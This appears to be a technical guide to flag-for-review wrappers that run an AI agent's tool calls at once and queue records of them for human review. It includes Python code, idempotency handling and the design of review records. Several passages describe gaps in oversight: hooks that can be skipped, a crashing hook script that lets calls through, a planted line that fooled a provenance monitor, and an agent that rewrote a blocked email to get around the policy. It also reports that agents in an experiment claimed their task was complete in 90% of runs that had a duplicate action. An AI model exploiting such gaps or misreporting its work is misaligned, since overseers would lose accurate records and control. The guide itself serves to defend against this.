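# Flag-for-Review Wrappers: Running an AI Agent's Tool Calls at Once and Recording Them for Human Review

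## What flag-for-review means and how it differs from approval and logging

A flag-for-review wrapper is code that sits between an AI agent and its tools. When the agent requests an action, such as a payment or an email, the wrapper lets it run immediately and adds a record to a queue, where a person later reads the record and decides whether the action was right. Flag-for-review lies between the more familiar methods of approval, where the agent needs a person's permission before it acts, and logging, where it acts freely and leaves an entry in a log.

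### The agent loop

An agent, in this sense, is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model only produces output; the software carries out the actions. Take an online shop whose support agent has four tools: `look_up_order` reads an order from the shop's database, `issue_refund` sends money back to a customer, `send_email` writes to a customer, and `delete_account` removes a customer's account. A customer complains about order 8812 and wants 40 euros back. The steps below follow the loop in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models:

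1. The software sends the model the customer's message, together with a description of each tool and the parameters it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given parameters. Here it requests `look_up_order` for order 8812.
3. The software runs the function.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
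5. The model replies again, this time with a call to `issue_refund` for order 8812 and 40 euros. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until a reply contains no tool call, usually because the model has written its final answer.

The model never receives the code behind `issue_refund`. It gets the description and, afterwards, the result. So there is a gap between steps 2 and 3 in which a request exists and no money has moved, and the shop's own software controls that gap. A wrapper goes there. (Some tools leave no such gap. Anthropic runs web search on its own servers, for instance, and the search has usually finished by the time the developer's software sees the call. None of the shop's four tools works this way.)

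`look_up_order` changes nothing. The other three tools have side effects, meaning changes outside the conversation, and the choice of arrangement matters most for calls to these tools.

### One refund under three arrangements

Suppose the model requests the refund at 14:02, and the employee who oversees the agent next sits down at 16:30.

| | Pre-approval | Flag-for-review | Plain logging |
|---|---|---|---|
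| When the refund runs | 16:30, if the employee allows it | 14:02 | 14:02 |
| What the agent does until 16:30 | Waits for an answer on the refund | Carries on, and may already have emailed the customer | Carries on |
| What the employee decides | Whether the shop will pay | Whether the shop was right to pay | Nothing, unless something prompts a look at the log |
| What the employee can still change | The amount, the order number, or the whole payment | Only what comes next: recovering the money, writing to the customer, restricting the agent | The same, but only after noticing a problem |

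Ready-made pre-approval is easy to find. *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, a guide to n8n's workflow automation product, describes a workflow that pauses and sends a reviewer the tool's name and parameters through Slack or another channel. If the reviewer approves, the tool runs. If not, the product cancels the action and informs the agent. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, lets the reviewer approve or reject the call, and also edit it or answer in the tool's place. Review after the call has run can't offer editing. With pre-approval, an employee who sees that the customer is owed 14 euros instead of 40 can correct the amount before any money leaves the shop.

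LangChain also lets developers exempt calls from the pause, either by tool or by a condition on the parameters, so the shop could hold only refunds above 50 euros. The reviewer never sees exempt calls. That rule would exempt the 40-euro refund on order 8812, which may be too small to justify making the customer wait but large enough that someone should check it.

Under flag-for-review, the agent gets its result straight away and moves on. The employee opens the queue at 16:30, reads what the agent did and what the payment system returned, and gives a verdict. The shop learns from a rejection that the refund was wrong and that somebody needs to follow up, but the rejection does not bring the 40 euros back.

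Plain logging may produce exactly the same record as flag-for-review, but nobody has the job of reading it. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Its specification *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call and that client software should log tool usage for audit, but it has no queue of executed calls that await a verdict. A scheme from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, includes approval, review and logging, and grants agents more freedom as their trust score rises. A human approves high-risk actions for agents that score 41 to 70, anomalies go to review for those at 71 to 90, and above that only an audit after the fact remains. The middle tier flags anomalies, whereas a wrapper can flag every call.

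### A definition in three conditions

A call is under flag-for-review when three things are true of it:

1. The call has already run.
2. A record of the call exists.
3. A person owes a verdict on it.

"Run" here means that the software passed the call to the tool and nothing is holding back its effect, whether or not the call succeeded. A refund that the payment system refused still belongs in the queue, since the reviewer may want to know why the agent tried it. Without the first condition, the reviewer is deciding on a proposal, which is pre-approval. Without the second, the reviewer can judge only the agent's own account of what it did.

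The third condition is the easiest to neglect because it concerns staff, not software. "Owes" means that a particular person or team has the task, and that the task stays open until they finish it. LangChain's guide *Annotation queues* describes a feature of its LangSmith product that is close to flag-for-review. Developers add completed runs to a queue, either by hand or through a rule that selects runs with, for example, errors or low user scores. If the queue has assigned reviewers, an item counts as completed only when all of them have submitted a review, and comments from other colleagues do not count. The feature serves mainly to grade an agent's output and collect examples for later testing, however, so a shop would have to add its own procedure for what happens after a bad verdict.

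Programmers faced the same choice long before AI agents existed. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Glossary* defines two policies for code changes. Under Review-Then-Commit, a change needs approval before it enters the code. Under Commit-Then-Review, developers make changes at will, and a colleague may veto them afterwards. The second policy resembles flag-for-review but lacks the third condition, because review is optional and silence counts as consent. In flag-for-review, the record stays open if nobody responds. Apache warns that the lack of mandatory review in Commit-Then-Review may let more bugs through.

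A late objection can also achieve more at Apache than at the shop. An Apache veto forces the developers to revert the change, which their version control system lets them do. The shop can't take back an email that the customer has already read.

### Hard cases

Suppose the shop's mail server holds each outgoing message for 30 seconds and offers a cancel button. The agent has called `send_email` and received a success message, but the customer has received nothing and an employee can still stop the email. The side effect has not happened yet, so this is not flag-for-review. It is not pre-approval either, because the email goes out if nobody reacts. The Apache Software Foundation calls this kind of decision lazy consensus, meaning that people assume consent when nobody objects within a set period, which is three days in Apache's own example. A 30-second hold helps only an employee who is watching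 the screen at the time, not the one who sits down at 16:30. Once the hold expires, the email can enter the review queue like any other executed call.

A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that someone must merge before they take effect. At the self-driving company Nuro, research agents work overnight and return finished pull requests for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent. Engineers there see the work after the agent has done it, but the merge is still subject to pre-approval because the main code doesn't change until a person accepts the pull request. The commands the agent ran overnight, however, have already had their effects, and a pull request lists changed files, not every command. If an agent emptied a test database along the way, an engineer could approve flawless code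 without ever learning about it. To put the commands under flag-for-review, the company would need a record of them and someone responsible for reading it.

A log that staff open only when a customer complains is plain logging, however detailed it is. If a complaint about order 8812 leads a manager to assign the refund to a colleague for a verdict, that one call now meets all three conditions. The day's other refunds do not, including any that were too generous, since customers have little reason to complain about those.

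In the fourth case, the auto mode that Anthropic announced, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) does the checking instead of a person. It checks each tool call before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. A blocked call fails the first condition because it never ran. A call that passes the check has run, but it fails the third condition because no person has to give a verdict on it. This check and flag-for-review do different jobs, so the shop could use both, with the classifier blocking calls it classifies as dangerous and the employee reading the rest afterwards.

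Product names don't reliably indicate whether a product uses flag-for-review, approval or logging. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* includes a "notify" tier, in which medium-risk actions proceed "with operator awareness". If awareness means a message in a channel where nobody has to respond, the tier amounts to logging with an alert. The automation vendor Magical offers "Supervised Autonomy", which Sam B. describes in *Human intervention and review* as an agent that acts immediately while a human reviewer sees its decisions within a set time. This fits the definition of flag-for-review well if the reviewer must respond. But the same help page includes an instruction to insert a checkpoint immediately before the agent would complete the action, which sounds more like an approval gate. Buyers would benefit from testing whether the action has taken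 effect by the time the reviewer sees it.

### Two meanings of "pending"

The word "pending" causes confusion. In an approval queue, the action is pending. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, has examples with a list called `pendingApprovals`. In one pattern, the software records the pending method and its arguments, then pauses before the tool executes. LangChain uses the word the same way. An interrupt stays pending until someone answers it, and the tool runs only after that.

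In a flag-for-review queue, "pending" means that the action has already run but no one has reviewed it. The refund on order 8812 went out at 14:02 and was still marked "pending" at 16:30. An employee used to approval queues could easily assume that no money had moved and leave the item until the next day. That delay would make the customer wait another day if the refund needed approval, but because the refund has already gone out, it gives the agent another day to repeat a mistake.

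"Reject" can also be confusing, because rejecting a pending approval stops the action, while rejecting a flagged call means judging a completed action to be wrong. Missed deadlines have different effects too. In Cloudflare's example, an approval request expires after seven days and the expense never goes through, whereas a flagged refund stands even if nobody reviews it by the deadline.

The remedy is to record execution status and review status in separate fields. The first describes what happened to the call, and the second describes the progress of the human review. For order 8812 at 16:30, they read "succeeded" and "pending". The label on the reviewer's screen can also help. LangSmith's queues use "Needs Review", which is harder to mistake for a question about whether to act.

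### Why people want it, and what it gives up

Pre-approval causes delays. The customer with order 8812 would have waited two and a half hours for a decision that probably takes ten seconds. AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if the reviewer is away and nobody has set a timeout or named a substitute.

Another problem with approval prompts is that people who see many of them start to approve by habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. AWS likewise lists sending every action through human review, whatever its risk, as a mistake that tires reviewers and leads to rubber-stamp approvals. If most approvals are reflexes, the shop accepts the delay and gets little protection in return. Review after the fact lets the employee choose when to look. It also shows the result as well as the request, which is why Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, argue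 that such "post-facto validation" is often easier. But people can click through a review queue just as absent-mindedly.

In exchange, the shop gives up the ability to stop the first harmful act, which happens before anyone reviews it. If the agent misunderstands the returns policy and wrongly pays out 40 euros every ten minutes from 14:02, it will have made fifteen such payments by 16:30, 600 euros in all. A verdict at that point can only prevent further payments. If the agent calls `delete_account` on the wrong customer, that one call may do all the damage before the employee sees it in the queue.

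## How the wrapper runs a tool call and records it

The simplest wrapper runs the tool and then notes what happened. In Python, with `TOOLS` as a dictionary that maps tool names to functions, it takes a few lines:

```python
log = []

def call_tool(name, params):
    result = TOOLS[name](**params)
    log.append({"tool": name, "params": params,
                "result": result, "status": "succeeded"})
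    return result
```

This is enough for a refund that goes through. The shop pays out the 40 euros at 14:02, and the wrapper adds an entry to the list that the employee can read at 16:30. But many of the calls that most need review are missing from the list.

If `issue_refund` raises an error, Python leaves `call_tool` before it reaches the `append` line, so the call gets no entry. The same happens when the request to the payment service times out, even though the service may have moved the money. If the process crashes just after a refund, that refund isn't recorded either. And because the list is kept in memory, a restart at 15:00 erases all of that day's entries before the employee can review them.

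Python runs a `finally` block even after an error, so saving the entry to a database from that block would record calls that raise errors and keep the entries after a restart. The crash would still leave the refund unrecorded, because no code placed after the refund can run once the process has stopped.

### Writing the record first

The remedy is to save a record before the tool runs and complete it afterwards. This version uses SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a file:

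```python
import json, sqlite3, uuid

db = sqlite3.connect("review.db")
db.execute("""CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS records
              (id TEXT PRIMARY KEY, tool TEXT, params TEXT,
               execution_status TEXT, result TEXT, review_status TEXT)""")

class Refused(Exception):
    """A tool raises this when it certainly changed nothing."""

def call_tool(name, params):
    route = choose_route(name, params)           # "run", "flag" or "hold"
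    if route == "hold":
        return hold_for_approval(name, params)   # the tool does not run yet
    record_id = str(uuid.uuid4())
    review = "pending" if route == "flag" else None
    with db:                                     # commits at the end of the block
        db.execute("INSERT INTO records VALUES (?, ?, ?, 'started', NULL, ?)",
                   (record_id, name, json.dumps(params), review))
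    try:
        result = TOOLS[name](**params, key=record_id)
        status = "succeeded"
    except Refused as error:
        result, status = f"Refused: {error}", "failed"
    except Exception as error:                   # timeout, lost connection, ...
        result, status = f"Outcome unknown: {error}", "unknown"
    try:
        with db:
            db.execute("""UPDATE records SET execution_status = ?, result = ?
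                          WHERE id = ?""",
                       (status, json.dumps(result, default=str), record_id))
    except Exception:
        alert_staff(record_id)                   # the record stays at "started"
    return result
```

The function first picks a route for the call, using rules described in a later section. A call to `look_up_order` would normally run without needing review, so its record has no review status. The refund also runs, but it goes into the queue for human review. A call on the "hold" route needs approval before it can run.

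The `INSERT` then commits a record with the status "started". The record is now on disk, so evidence of the call survives a crash and restart. Databases protect their own data in the same way, by logging a change before applying it, which is called write-ahead logging.

The code records a call as "failed" only when the tool certainly changed nothing, for instance because the payment service refused to refund an order that the shop had already refunded in full. It records every unrecognised error as "unknown". If it wrongly recorded "failed" after a timeout, the agent or an employee might issue the refund again, whereas after a needless "unknown" somebody just has to do a quick lookup.

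The last `try` block handles a database failure while the refund is running, so the agent still gets the refund's result. If the agent received a database error instead, it might call `issue_refund` again for a refund that had already gone through.

Ordinary code writes all of this, and the model has no part in it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend this division because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They also want the records in a store that the agent can't modify. The file `review.db` meets that requirement only as long as none of the agent's tools can write to it. (The six columns are a bare minimum; the next section has the full list, along with ways to detect tampering.)

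### Why the record and the refund can't be one step

It would be better still if the record and the refund were atomic, meaning that either both happen or neither does. A database can promise this for its own rows. But the refund takes place on the payment company's computers, and the shop's database has no control over them. One of the two changes always comes first, and a crash can fall in between. As Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* points out, two computers that exchange messages over a network already form a distributed system, with all the inconsistency this brings. (Stripe is a payment company.)

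So the shop can only choose which inconsistency a crash might leave. If the wrapper writes the record after making the payment, a crash between the two steps leaves an unrecorded payment that nobody knows to look for. Writing the record first means that a crash leaves a record with no known outcome, which a database query can find quickly.

`delete_account` may be an exception. If customer accounts and review records are in the same database, one transaction covers both:

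```python
with db:
    db.execute("DELETE FROM accounts WHERE id = ?", (account_id,))
    db.execute("INSERT INTO records VALUES (?, ?, ?, 'succeeded', NULL, 'pending')",
               (record_id, "delete_account", json.dumps(params)))
```

If a crash interrupts the transaction, the database undoes both statements, so the wrapper doesn't need a "started" record. However, if the database rejects the deletion, it also discards the record, so the wrapper has to save the failed attempt in a separate transaction. The transaction also covers only changes in the database. If deleting an account also removes the customer from an outside mailing service, the wrapper has to treat that removal like the refund.

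### Leftover "started" records

After a crash, some records stay at "started" indefinitely. A small job can check every minute for any that are older than the tool's maximum run time.

For each tool, the job needs a way to check whether the effect occurred, without causing it again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, build such checks into a wrapper and let them return true, false or unknown. The check has to match the whole intended effect. For order 8812, it looks in the payment service for a refund of 40 euros that carries this record's identifier. A check that accepted any refund on the order would also accept one that a colleague made last week. Stripe lets customers attach such an identifier to an object as metadata, and recommends doing so for this purpose.

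If the check finds the refund, the job changes the record to "succeeded". If it finds nothing, the job should set the status to "unknown" and refer the matter to a person, because the refund may still be on its way. Re-running the call automatically is risky, since a colleague may have settled the complaint some other way in the meantime.

Mansoor and colleagues tested their wrapper in 300 simulated runs with one model and two tasks, and found fewer duplicate actions at a similar rate of task success. Their published algorithm reports a failure if the check still returns "unknown" after the last permitted attempt. This doesn't suit a review record, because an employee who reads "failed" next to order 8812 may well pay the customer again.

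### A refund that times out

In the timeout case, the payment service has acted but the shop can't tell. An idempotency key is an identifier that the shop sends with a request so that sending the request again doesn't repeat its effect. In the code above, the record's `id` is also the idempotency key.

| Time | Shop's software | Payment service | Execution status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | Saves the record, then sends the refund with its key | | started |
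| 14:02:01 | Waits | Refunds 40 euros and saves its response under the key; the network loses the response | started |
| 14:02:31 | Stops waiting | | started |
| 14:02:35 | Sends the same request with the same key | Recognises the key, returns the saved response and moves no money | started |
| 14:02:36 | Receives the response | | succeeded |

The customer gets 40 euros once. Without the key, the request at 14:02:35 would have looked like a new refund, and if order 8812 had cost more than 80 euros, the service might well have paid it. The retry belongs inside `issue_refund` so that every attempt carries the same key. If all attempts time out, the function raises the error and the wrapper records "unknown".

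Payment companies handle repeated requests differently, which affects how to write the retry. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes two versions of the company's API. In version 1, once a request has begun to execute, Stripe saves the first response and returns it for every repeat, even if it was a 500 error. Stripe also rejects a repeat whose parameters differ from the original's. Version 2 retries failed or partly finished work and returns an updated response.

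Stripe's *Advanced error handling* covers the awkward cases for version 1:

- A response with code 409 can mean that the first request is still running. The software should wait and try again with the same key, because a new key could start a second refund.
- A response with code 500 leaves the outcome open. Repeating the request only brings back the saved 500, so the software has to look up the refund itself.
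- Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. After that, the same key can trigger a new payment.

Because of the 24-hour limit, an employee who opens an "unknown" refund on Monday can no longer retry it safely if the agent issued it on Friday. The automatic retries and checks therefore need to run within minutes, without waiting for the reviewer.

Other payment companies offer keys too. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* lists refunds among the requests that accept one. Adyen limits keys to 64 characters and Stripe limits them to 255, so the 36-character identifiers in the code above fit both. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its content and a time interval. This is riskier than saving a random identifier in the record, because a retry just after the interval ends gets a different key, and two identical payments that the shop intended could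 share one.

### When the agent itself tries again

Like the shop's software, the model may retry a refund by calling `issue_refund` again after it receives "Outcome unknown". The code above would give this new tool call a new record and a new key, so the key would no longer prevent a second refund.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate an action after a fault. The test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing and email, and compares each run with a ledger of what took place. The study covers nine models and 25,930 runs. The six strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs in which the service had acted but its response was lost, because they checked before they retried. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Li caused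 these faults on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often faults occur.

Keys reduced duplicates far more than better models did. When every tool that needed a key accepted one, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it. None of the 432 retries that kept the original key produced a duplicate.

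The wrapper, not the model, should therefore supply the key. Before creating a new key, it can look for an unsettled record with the same tool, order number and amount. If it finds one, it reuses that record's key and exact saved parameters, because a refund reason worded differently the second time would trigger Stripe's parameter check. Once the first refund has succeeded, an identical later call gets a new key and issues another refund. The reviewer has to decide whether that refund was a mistake or was for a second damaged item.

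The message that the wrapper returns also affects what the agent does next. In one of Li's tests, a protective layer returned a message saying it would check before any retry. With that message, one strong model asked a human for help in 3% of the runs with a delayed request, down from 12%, and its duplicates in those runs rose from 50% to 71%. The "Outcome unknown" message in the code doesn't promise a check.

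The shop cannot rely on the agent's closing message either. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs that had a duplicate.

### Tools that accept no key

Email is harder because mail systems often don't accept an idempotency key. If `send_email` times out and the Sent folder is empty, the email is either lost or delayed.

Li proves that no amount of checking solves this. Consider any rule that relies only on what the shop can observe and always gets a lost email resent within a time T. Let λ be the delay before a sent email shows up in the folder. If the original email goes out later than T + λ after the timeout, the shop can observe nothing before the resend that distinguishes it from a lost email. The shop therefore resends it, and the customer gets two emails.

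Waiting helps if the delay has a known limit. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited 120 seconds before checking got the right result in 99% of runs. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs.

The shop's software may resend an order confirmation, because a second copy does little harm. If the email contains a voucher code that the mail system generates new for each message, it is better to leave the record at "unknown" and let a person find out what happened.

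General-purpose retry code doesn't make this distinction. Li tried a layer that automatically repeated every request after a timeout or server error, as many software libraries do by default. The share of runs in which each action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Developers who add a wrapper should check which requests the underlying libraries already repeat.

### Parallel calls

A model can request several tools in a single reply. Suppose it requests the refund and an email promising the customer 40 euros. If the software runs both at once and the payment service rejects the refund, the shop has promised money it hasn't sent. The email's record is marked "succeeded" and, on its own, shows no sign of the problem.

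As a precaution, the wrapper can give both records an identifier for the reply they came from, so that the reviewer can see them together. It can also run calls with side effects one at a time and go back to the model as soon as one doesn't succeed. Lookups can still run in parallel.

Simultaneous calls can also exceed a limit. If the shop allows at most 50 euros of refunds per order and two 40-euro refunds on order 8812 run at the same time, the wrapper may find a total of zero for both and let both go ahead. To prevent this, it has to check the limit and write the "started" record in a single transaction that locks the database for writing from the start, so that the second check counts the first refund. Code that runs calls in several threads also needs a separate database connection for each thread, because Python's SQLite library by default doesn't let one thread use a connection created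 in another.

### When the record store is down

In the code above, a broken database stops the agent's tools, because the `INSERT` raises an error and the refund never runs. The wrapper could instead let the refund run without a record, but then it would not be flagged for review and nobody would notice.

The choice can differ by tool. `look_up_order` can continue because it changes nothing, but `delete_account` should stop. For refunds, a reasonable compromise is to save the record to a local file, continue up to a small total fixed in advance, and move the records to the database when it is back. Always continuing would also invite attacks. Shah and Kathrotia mention that someone who can steer an agent may try to overflow the log so that records go missing.

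Developers can easily make this choice by accident. LangChain's *Custom middleware* advises them not to let errors in their added code crash the agent. This is generally sensible, but a developer who catches and ignores a failed `INSERT` has chosen to continue without a record. Claude Code lets developers attach scripts to tool calls, and a script's exit code determines whether the call goes ahead. Crosley, in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, warns that exit code 2 blocks the call but exit code 1 doesn't. A Python script that crashes because the database is down ends with exit code 1, so the tool runs.

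### Where to attach the wrapper

The wrapper can sit at several points between the model's request and the outside world.

| Place | Calls it records | Calls it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool function | All calls to that function, whatever framework runs the agent | Calls to functions that nobody wrapped |
| Framework middleware | All tool calls that the framework runs | Scripts and agents outside the framework |
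| Events or hooks | Calls for which the product triggers the event | Calls that the product exempts |
| Gateway with the credentials | All requests that need those credentials | Effects that need no credentials, such as changes to local files |

Wrapping each tool's function is the easiest option for a team with only a few tools, but someone may later add a tool without the wrapper. Routing every call through a single `call_tool`, as above, reduces that risk.

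Middleware is code that a framework runs around each step of the agent loop. In LangChain, the place for it is `wrap_tool_call`, which receives the request and a `handler` function that runs the tool. A wrapper can call the handler once, several times for retries, or not at all to hold the call. The core of a flag-for-review version is short:

```python
from langchain.agents.middleware import wrap_tool_call

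@wrap_tool_call
def flag_for_review(request, handler):
    record_id = start_record(request.tool_call)      # commits "started"
    try:
        message = handler(request)                   # runs the tool
    except Exception as error:
        finish_record(record_id, "unknown", str(error))
        raise
    failed = getattr(message, "status", None) == "error"
    finish_record(record_id, "unknown" if failed else "succeeded", message)
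    return message
```

The code checks for `"error"` because a failing tool doesn't always raise an exception. According to LangChain's *wrap_tool_call*, exceptions pass through unless developers have configured the framework to handle them. If they have, the handler may return an ordinary message with the status "error", and code that looked only for exceptions would mark a refused refund as "succeeded". Agents that run asynchronously need a separate function, `awrap_tool_call`.

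The order of middleware also affects the record. LangChain nests middleware so that the first in the list surrounds all the others. If the recording code comes first and retry code comes after it, three attempts at a refund produce one record. Middleware can also change parameters, so a record made at the outer edge may contain an amount that never reached the payment service. A recorder is more accurate in last place, right next to the tool, although LangChain suggests placing critical middleware first. In last place it produces one record per attempt, and all of them need the same key.

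Events and hooks are notifications that a product sends at fixed moments. Symfony's *Human in the Loop*, a guide to a PHP framework, uses the `ToolCallRequested` event, sent before each tool call, to let the developer's code allow the call, deny it or substitute a result. A wrapper can use this event to create a "started" record, but it needs another event after the tool has run to complete the record. Claude Code provides both, with `PreToolUse` before the call and `PostToolUse` or `PostToolUseFailure` after it. A wrapper that used only the later events would miss crashed calls, as the five-line version does.

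Hooks don't run in every case, and the documentation lists some exceptions. Anthropic notes that calls to one tool, `EndConversation`, skip both `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse`. Pydantic, which makes another agent framework, documents a hook that runs around each step under the usual methods, but not when developers loop over the steps with a bare `async for`. A change in how the shop starts its agent could switch off part of its recording without any error message.

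A gateway is a separate service that the agent's requests pass through. It is the strongest option if it alone holds the password for the payment service, because the agent then cannot issue a refund without going through it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, gives a related reason for control at the network boundary: most changes an agent can make to the outside world need an outgoing request. A gateway also does not depend on the framework. Li placed a protective layer in the server that offered the tools and used it unchanged with three different agent products.

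The gateway's weakness is that it receives a call such as "refund 40 euros on order 8812" without the customer's complaint, unless the agent's software sends that too. It also needs a default for unfamiliar tools. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a gateway extension that checks tool calls against usage limits but treats any tool it has not yet classified as out of scope and skips those limits. For a review wrapper, it is safer to queue a new tool's calls for review until someone decides otherwise.

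### How much time it adds

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the delay added by a system called Aegis, which is unrelated to the gateway extension of the same name. Over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, the 95th percentile was 14.7 and the 99th was 23.1. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of even a fast response.

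Unlike a flag-for-review wrapper, Aegis inspects each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. The measured time includes extracting the call's content, a network round trip, a risk classification and a policy check. A flag-for-review wrapper can skip the classification but needs two database commits, which aren't listed among the timed steps. The Aegis figures make a delay of milliseconds plausible, and a shop can easily measure its own.

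Checking a tool call with a language model would slow the wrapper far more than recording the call. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds its checks into an operating system, reports 0.73 microseconds for an audit log entry and 358 milliseconds for a language-model check.

### What the wrapper can't record

A wrapper records only the calls that pass through it, so it can't record calls to server-side tools like Anthropic's web search. It also doesn't record refunds that an employee issues by hand, though that omission may be intentional.

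A record leaves out more when a single call can do many things. Suppose a developer gives the support agent a fifth tool, `run_shell`, which executes any command on the shop's server. The agent calls it with `python cleanup.py`, and the script deletes 300 accounts. The wrapper adds one record to the queue, with the command as its only parameter and "done" as the result. Every field is accurate, but the reviewer can't tell from the record that the script deleted any accounts.

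Recording at a lower level helps somewhat. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) combines a log of tool requests and responses with a log of every shell command and a watcher for file changes. Comparing these records with the agent's own account exposes errors, such as when an agent reports searching the Montreal region but its call specified Ashburn. But for `cleanup.py`, the command log would contain only the script's name, and the file watcher would not detect deletions in a remote database.

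*AgentBouncer* (2026) works below the level of the tool call. The agent's software notifies it when a tool starts and finishes. In between, AgentBouncer intercepts the program's requests to the operating system and the network, links each one to the tool call that caused it, and allows or denies it. A review wrapper could use the same links to list a command's effects under its record. But the reviewer would then face hundreds of technical entries for one command, so giving the agent narrow tools is usually better. For example, `delete_account` takes one customer at a time and produces a record that a person can judge.

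Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels among the problems their design leaves open. The shop can at least detect their use afterwards. The payment company lists every refund, whether or not the wrapper recorded it, so the shop can compare that list with the review records each night to find any refund that bypassed the wrapper. It can check the mail server's log and the table of customer accounts in the same way.

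## What a review record contains

The database table in the code above has six columns: an identifier, the tool, its parameters, the execution status, the result and the review status. These are enough to find a refund after a crash, but not to judge whether it was right. At 16:30 the employee would read that `issue_refund` successfully refunded 40 euros for order 8812. The entry wouldn't show when the money was sent, what the customer had asked for, whether the order was still within the returns period, or which of the shop's rules allowed the call to run without approval.

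A fuller record of the same refund, before anyone has reviewed it, could look like this:

```json
{
  "record_id": "3b0c7e52-9a1f-4d6e-8c24-71f5a2d0be96",
  "tool_call_id": "call_0002",
  "reply_id": "reply_0002",
  "session_id": "chat_5521",
  "trace_id": "5f1d2c8ab7e94036a1c07d3e9b62f458",

  "tool": {"name": "issue_refund", "version": "2.3.0"},
  "params_requested": {"order": "8812", "amount": "40.00", "currency": "EUR",
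                       "reason": "Lamp arrived cracked"},
  "params_executed":  {"order": "8812", "amount": "40.00", "currency": "EUR",
                       "reason": "Lamp arrived cracked"},
  "facts_on_file": {"delivered_on": "2026-09-08", "order_customer": "cust_2071",
                    "refunded_before": "0.00",
                    "source_record": "c41d90aa-6e27-4f13-b5d8-0e9a37c2641f",
                    "read_at": "2026-10-05T14:01:52+02:00"},

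  "execution_status": "succeeded",
  "result": {"refund_id": "rf_3051", "amount": "40.00", "currency": "EUR"},
  "error": null,
  "started_at": "2026-10-05T14:02:00+02:00",
  "finished_at": "2026-10-05T14:02:01+02:00",

  "agent": {"name": "support-agent", "version": "14",
            "model": "example-model-2026-08"},
  "on_behalf_of": {"customer": "cust_2071", "delegated_by": null,
                   "message_id": "chat_5521/1",
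                   "message": "My lamp from order 8812 arrived cracked. I want 40 euros back."},

  "flag": {"reason": "refund_up_to_50_euros", "policy_version": "refunds-7",
           "approval_id": null},
  "undo": {"operation": "cancel_refund", "reference": "rf_3051",
           "deadline": "2026-10-05T15:00:00+02:00"},
  "review": {"status": "pending", "assigned_to": "support-leads",
             "reviewer": null, "verdict": null, "note": null, "decided_at": null}
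}
```

The wrapper stores the amounts as text so that no program rounds them. When a field has no value, the wrapper writes `null` instead of omitting the field. `"error": null` means the tool reported no error, whereas a missing `error` field could also mean that nobody recorded whether there was one.

### What each field is for

The record has several identifiers because people look for it in different ways. `record_id` identifies the record itself and is also the idempotency key. `tool_call_id` links the record to the model's request, `reply_id` links it to other calls from the same reply, and `session_id` links it to the whole conversation. Developers can use `trace_id` to find the technical logs of the servers involved.

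The wrapper must make these links itself, not take them from text that a tool returns. Shah and Kathrotia report an experiment in which researchers replayed old agent logs through an automatic monitor. A single planted line defeated a simple check on where data came from in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that produced it fixed this weakness.

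`session_id` matters most when a reviewer needs to see one call to understand another. Suppose the agent requests a refund of 60 euros, the wrapper holds it for approval because it exceeds 50 euros, and an employee refuses. The agent then issues a refund of 40 euros, which needs no approval. The record of the 40-euro refund looks harmless on its own. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case in which a policy check blocks an email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who can't see the first attempt can't tell whether the second was an ordinary email or a way around the policy.

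The record should include the tool's version because the same parameters can have different effects in different versions. If version 2.2 of `issue_refund` took the amount in cents and version 2.3 takes it in euros, an amount of 40 is a refund of €0.40 in version 2.2 and €40 in version 2.3.

`params_requested` holds the parameters the model sent, and `params_executed` holds the ones the tool received. They usually match. When they don't, something between the model and the tool changed the call, and the shop should look for the fault there. The `reason` in both is the model's own wording, so it is evidence only of what the agent claimed about the lamp.

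`result` holds the payment service's response, including a refund ID that lets the employee find the payment in that service's records. `error` holds the error message after a refusal or a timeout. The two times show how long the call took. Together with `decided_at`, they also give the review lag, which is the time between a call's execution and a person's verdict on it. Existing agent logs often lack this kind of information. Shah and Kathrotia report that the logs in the replay experiment never contained timestamps and rarely contained approvals, so for rules that depend on earlier events, the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action.

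The agent's version and the model's name let the shop find related mistakes. If version 14 of the agent misreads the returns policy, a search for that version brings up every other refund it issued. "Version" should cover the agent's instructions as well as its code, because changing a sentence in the instructions can change what the agent does.

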